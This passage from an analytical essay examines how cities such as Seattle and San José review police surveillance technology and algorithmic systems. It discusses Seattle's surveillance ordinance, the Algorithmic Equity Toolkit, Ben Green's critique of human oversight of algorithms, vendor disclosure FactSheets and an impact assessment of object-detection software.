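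The state law had this effect because it set rules that every police force had to meet, whether or not a department had proposed something for a council to weigh. Seattle had to stop using its existing system while it dealt with those rules. Seattle's own ordinance sets no such minimum. The council must consider civil liberties, but it can then approve almost anything.

A general rule has disadvantages too. It applies only to the technology that legislators had in mind, so Seattle's cameras stayed on while its plate readers were suspended. Because of the suspension, the NYU auditors did not assess the readers' risks to civil liberties. If the city turns the readers back on, they will not have had the scrutiny that the cameras received.

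### What a resident can do in court

A resident who thinks the city has broken the ordinance can sue, but the right is weak. Suppose an unauthorised traffic camera feed helped the police find someone, who was injured as a result. That person would first have to learn that the feed existed, which the city's own reviewers did not discover until 2026. They would then have to give the city written notice and wait 90 days. If the city disconnected the feed during that time, a court might have nothing left to order, and the ordinance does not provide damages for the injury.

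The notice period usefully encourages the city to fix a violation quickly without paying lawyers to argue about it, and for most residents a disconnected camera is the result that matters. Other laws may also offer compensation for something like a wrongful arrest. But a department caught breaking the ordinance can often expect only to have to stop, so the strongest pressure to comply has to come from the council and the mayor.

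### Does the process change decisions?

Critics think the process mainly legitimises decisions that the city has already made. By the time residents can comment, a department has chosen a technology and written a document justifying it. If the technology is older, the department has often used it for years. The council then approves it over the working group's objections, and officials can answer later complaints by saying they followed the procedure. The Community Not Cameras Coalition, an activist group, wants the city to spend the money on anti-violence programs instead, but a procedure for reviewing one proposed technology is poorly suited to making that choice.

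Defenders of the process can reply that the alternative is worse, since the police bought social media monitoring tools in secret before 2017 and nobody could object until it was too late. With the SIRs, Barnett could compare a promise with the dashboard, and the Inspector General could see the neglect of private cameras. The process also takes time, during which a proposal can fail. The city considered a gunshot location system along with the cameras and never put it into use, although it may have had other reasons.

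They can also argue that the council is supposed to make the final decision. Under the law, most of the working group's members are meant to represent heavily surveilled groups, and councilmembers have to weigh those groups' interests against those of people who live with gun violence. Rantz cites a business-backed poll in which 75% of Seattle voters supported cameras to help with active investigations. The question was worded favorably, with no mention of indefinite storage or federal access, but a council that approves cameras is clearly not defying its voters.

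The defenders seem right about the records, since most of what the public now knows about the center's failings comes from reviewers and journalists who could check the center against an approved document. The defenders are also right that a council may overrule its advisers. But that defence is strongest when the council has looked at the evidence first, and the council voted for the camera expansion in September 2025 without waiting for the evidence it had asked for. The police were due to report on the first evaluation of the pilot about three months later.

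## Finer definitions and risk assessment as remedies

The 2019 study's two recommendations, built-in risk assessment and finer distinctions between kinds of information system, could change what a department has to find out and write down before Seattle's council votes, but they would not have made the council wait for the evaluation of the city's cameras.

### What would change in an SIR

Seattle's reviewers begin by deciding whether a product is surveillance technology. Under a finer definition, they would also have to decide whether the software only records data or also matches, predicts or recommends. The department would then describe each function separately in the SIR. For a plate reader, it would explain how each step from photograph to alert can go wrong.

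The distinction would be especially useful when a product changes. If the ordinance's rule on upgrades covered matching and predicting as well as data collection, it would be much harder to argue that software for finding a red coat in old footage was a minor update.

Risk assessment would add questions about how well the software works. The researchers later wrote a set for residents to put to officials, which they published in Krafft, Young and colleagues, *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (2021). Three of them would fit into an SIR almost unchanged:

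- What evidence is there, apart from the manufacturer's claims, that someone has independently tested the system's accuracy?
- How will the system perform in the place where the city plans to use it?
- How do its users learn to recognise and resolve errors?

To answer the question about their plate readers' local performance, Seattle's police would need to log every false alert, including matches to a car from the wrong state. The question about training also goes beyond the current SIR, which covers how staff learn the rules for using a technology. An officer could know all the data retention rules without knowing how often the technology is wrong.

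### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

These questions belong to the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which the researchers developed with the ACLU of Washington between March 2019 and March 2020. Two other civil rights groups took part: Densho, which preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The team also paid three panels of activists to criticise drafts. The finished toolkit has four parts:

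- **Flowchart.** Yes-or-no questions help a user work out whether a technology is an automated decision system (ADS). They cover, for example, whether it responds to input such as photos or location data, and whether it makes guesses or suggestions.
- **Questionnaire.** Some questions concern technical failures, where the system gets something wrong. Others concern injustices that can occur even when it works as intended, for instance because the city reuses the data for a new purpose.
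- **Worksheet.** Users collect what the vendor, the government and other sources say about a technology, then compare its intended uses with ways that someone could misuse it.
- **System map.** A diagram shows how surveillance data, databases and automated decisions fit together, and how developers, agencies and residents are involved.

The flowchart is the researchers' most direct attempt at the finer distinctions they had recommended. It leaves out the question of whether a machine can "see", because comparisons with people encourage the idea that only humanlike technology counts as AI. The researchers deliberately labeled technologies only as "probably" an ADS or probably not one, which leaves room to discuss odd cases such as some uses of Microsoft Excel. This tentative wording is sensible for a community meeting, but it would not work in an ordinance, where a department has to know whether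 it needs approval.

The toolkit was originally meant for government staff, who had missed the algorithms. According to Katell and colleagues, the plan in January 2019 was to give policymakers a way to identify algorithmic systems and a checklist of red flags. That June, after discussions with their main civil rights partner, the researchers decided to write for community organisers instead. Seattle's ordinance already let residents comment on each technology, and the toolkit could help them do so. Michael Katell, who led the project, wanted to "arm community members with the knowledge necessary to press public officials", as Keller-O’Donnell (2019) reported in *Team develops ‘Algorithmic Equity Toolkit’ at Data Science for Social Good program*.

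The content changed to suit the new audience. Data scientists who reviewed the drafts wanted full descriptions of machine learning concepts, but community members found these overwhelming. The team cut the technical material and added questions about how people use a system, including the one about training. The partner groups also wanted questions that were tough but answerable, because they hoped to get information from officials rather than stump them.

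The disadvantage is that residents enter the process only after city staff have screened out most products. Residents could apply the flowchart to the city's quarterly lists of these screening decisions, but a single list can cover more than a hundred items, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

### A one-hour pilot

The ACLU published the toolkit in May 2020. A month later, the team tested it with community members and advocates who had not seen it before, in an hour-long pilot on Zoom during a regular meeting of a civil rights coalition. After an introduction of less than a minute to each tool, participants applied the toolkit to one of three technologies: pretrial risk assessment, Clearview AI's face recognition app, and a local university's app for tracing COVID contacts. They described their thinking aloud as they worked.

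Krafft and colleagues report that participants could easily use the materials, whatever their technical background. Most said the questionnaire was very useful for their policy work, and some were surprised by how many technologies counted as automated decision systems under the flowchart. Two people working on state campaigns said they would draw on it.

This is encouraging about the writing, but it provides little evidence about whether the toolkit improves oversight. The participants already cared about the subject, and the toolkit's makers were asking for their opinions. The team had also chosen the technologies, so nobody had to pick out the algorithmic products from a long list of software. No official had to answer the questions, either. A more informative test would give city staff a few dozen products from a quarterly list, give half of the staff the flowchart, and compare what each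 group identified.

### Doubts about bias and review

The researchers themselves had doubts about the approach. *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity* (2020), their paper on lessons from the project, warns that describing the harm as "bias" suggests that more accurate data is the solution. People may then forget to ask whether a city should use the technology at all. An early version of the toolkit included a demonstration of how face recognition software performed on different skin tones. Katell and colleagues worried that users would see accuracy as the goal, when accurate face recognition could make surveillance more oppressive.

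The sample questions for an SIR have the same weakness. Even if Seattle's plate readers never misread a plate or confused two states, they could still record who parks outside a mosque or a political protest, a possibility that worried the community advocates in Keller-O'Donnell's account. If a city put cars with unpaid parking tickets on its list, the readers could also lead police to people whose only offence was being unable to pay. Error rates are useful, but a report that treated them as the whole risk would be worse than the current SIR, which at least covers civil liberties.

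Katell and colleagues also fear that people will hijack the review process. They point to environmental review, which wealthier communities have used to slow or stop developments they disliked, including affordable housing. They tentatively suggest an independent review of both risks and benefits. Seattle has had little trouble with this so far, since its council has generally approved what the police wanted. But a more demanding assessment would create more grounds for delay, which well-organised neighbourhoods would probably be better at using.

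### Making agencies prove their case

Seattle's plate readers depend on an officer and a dispatcher to catch the software's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that governments put too much faith in such checks. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. Among other problems, they tend to defer to the algorithm, and training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it.

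Human oversight can also give an agency someone to blame. After a false face recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The same chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks police leaders and the vendors were more responsible, because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

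A plate reader is an easier case, because comparing a few characters with a photograph is simpler than second-guessing a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend. Even so, Seattle could test how often its officers catch a misread, and Green's proposal would require evidence of that kind before a city adopted the system. It has two stages:

1. **Justification.** The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses are ruled out however accurate they are, and Green puts police face recognition among them. For other uses, the agency considers how far the decision needs individual judgment and whether rigorous, open tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. If people are going to oversee it, experiments must first show that they can, ideally with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job.
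2. **Approval.** The agency publishes its report, and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it.

Green models the approval stage for cities on surveillance ordinances, specifically the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. Cambridge requires a report, a public meeting and a council vote, much as Seattle does, so Green's proposal would mainly add a heavier burden of proof. An agency that lacked adequate evidence could not use the algorithm.

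Green uses Cambridge's ordinance as an example of a procedure and offers no evidence that the city's council makes good decisions. A council could still approve a weak justification, and a city may struggle to write a strong one. Green's standard of trustworthiness requires access to the source code and training data, which private companies usually own.

### What cities find out when they buy AI

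More recent research shows how hard it is to get even basic information from vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, has a FactSheet of 23 questions for companies that want to sell them AI. More than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees.

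The companies were fairly good at explaining what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some way of measuring performance. 22 FactSheets disclosed little or nothing relevant about training data. The numbers companies did give could be uninformative, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One vendor answered the performance question by stating how much time its product saved on writing reports.

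Some companies treat the FactSheet as advertising, but the gaps have other causes too. Vendors worry that competitors will get their answers through public records requests. Many build their products on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation, but that governments also need independent audits, trials or tests of their own.

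An SIR with better questions would run into the same problem. But FactSheets are voluntary, whereas a city has more leverage because its council can refuse a purchase. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes one such refusal by a city. A vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Under city policy, which required an AI review, that answer was unacceptable, so the IT director rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers had no authority to reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

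Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Their study is also the best of these sources on whether staff now recognise AI. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review. One employee in the study said that their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said that it had. The employee may simply not have heard about the purchase, whereas staff in Seattle knew about the technologies but did not think of them as algorithmic.

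City staff can often buy cheap software with a purchasing card, use a free product or accept a donation without going through the usual checks. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already has under contract. Even when a review takes place, reviewers may not know how to interpret the results. One privacy specialist told the researchers that her department couldn't tell whether a vendor's reported accuracy was good enough.

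Findings by Johnson and colleagues give some support to using surveillance laws as a starting point. Cities with surveillance ordinances already had community oversight for AI that fell under them. Employees in cities without surveillance or privacy policies spoke considerably more positively about AI for policing. With only seven cities, it's hard to know whether the policies made staff more cautious or whether cities that were already more cautious passed them.

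Progress since then seems uneven. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that municipalities generally lack mandatory registers of algorithms, standardised impact assessments and dedicated ways to complain about automated decisions. Seattle does better for surveillance technology. None of these studies had staff classify the products they were already using, so it isn't clear whether staff would now recognise a plate reader as an algorithmic system.

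### An assessment and a newspaper in San José

Even if a city asks good questions and residents give useful answers, the city still has to act on those answers. Meg Young has since studied this problem at Data & Society, a research institute whose Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab tests ways for communities to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. One of the lab's first three pilots was in San José, California.

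In July 2023 San José's council told staff to evaluate whether object detection software could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one district, and companies used the images to train software. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the companies were training it to find potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

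The city's digital privacy office expected objections and had already begun an impact assessment with the lab. Many of the residents who took part, most of whom worked for immigrant rights, feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know what the software was for, and they also talked about high rents and long waits for shelter, which no improvement to the software would fix.

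Their fear of enforcement was reasonable. According to Governing, a magazine on state and local government, the council had agreed in 2024 to develop policies to ban RVs near schools and create new tow-away zones. The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 RVs.

While the assessment was under way, the Guardian published a front-page article on the pilot. It raised many of the same concerns, and the public reacted fiercely. San José then dropped its plans to detect encampments and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, the city has continued to explore object detection for potholes, graffiti and illegal dumping.

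Young and Kneese credit the newspaper article with getting the city to respond. They seem right about the timing, but the assessment was not finished, so nobody knows what the city would have done with its findings alone. Most of the pressure came from the newspaper, but the assessment also contributed to the outcome. Residents had said during it that they wanted safer roads, which gave the city a better use for the software.

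Young and Kneese call impact assessment "largely procedural" because it brings people together and records their concerns but rarely forces an organisation to act. They recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials, hold more of the process in public and treat a slower timetable as a benefit in itself. They also suggest working with journalists and advocacy groups, but acknowledge that this could backfire because assessors often need the city's cooperation to examine a system.

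In June 2026, Data & Society and the GovAI Coalition published a guide to such assessments, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*. It shows government staff how to identify the people a system may affect and consult them before adopting it. The Seattle researchers had also written for government staff until 2019. Staff are better placed than residents to start an assessment early, as San José's privacy office did, but they may have less freedom to object when their superiors ignore the results.
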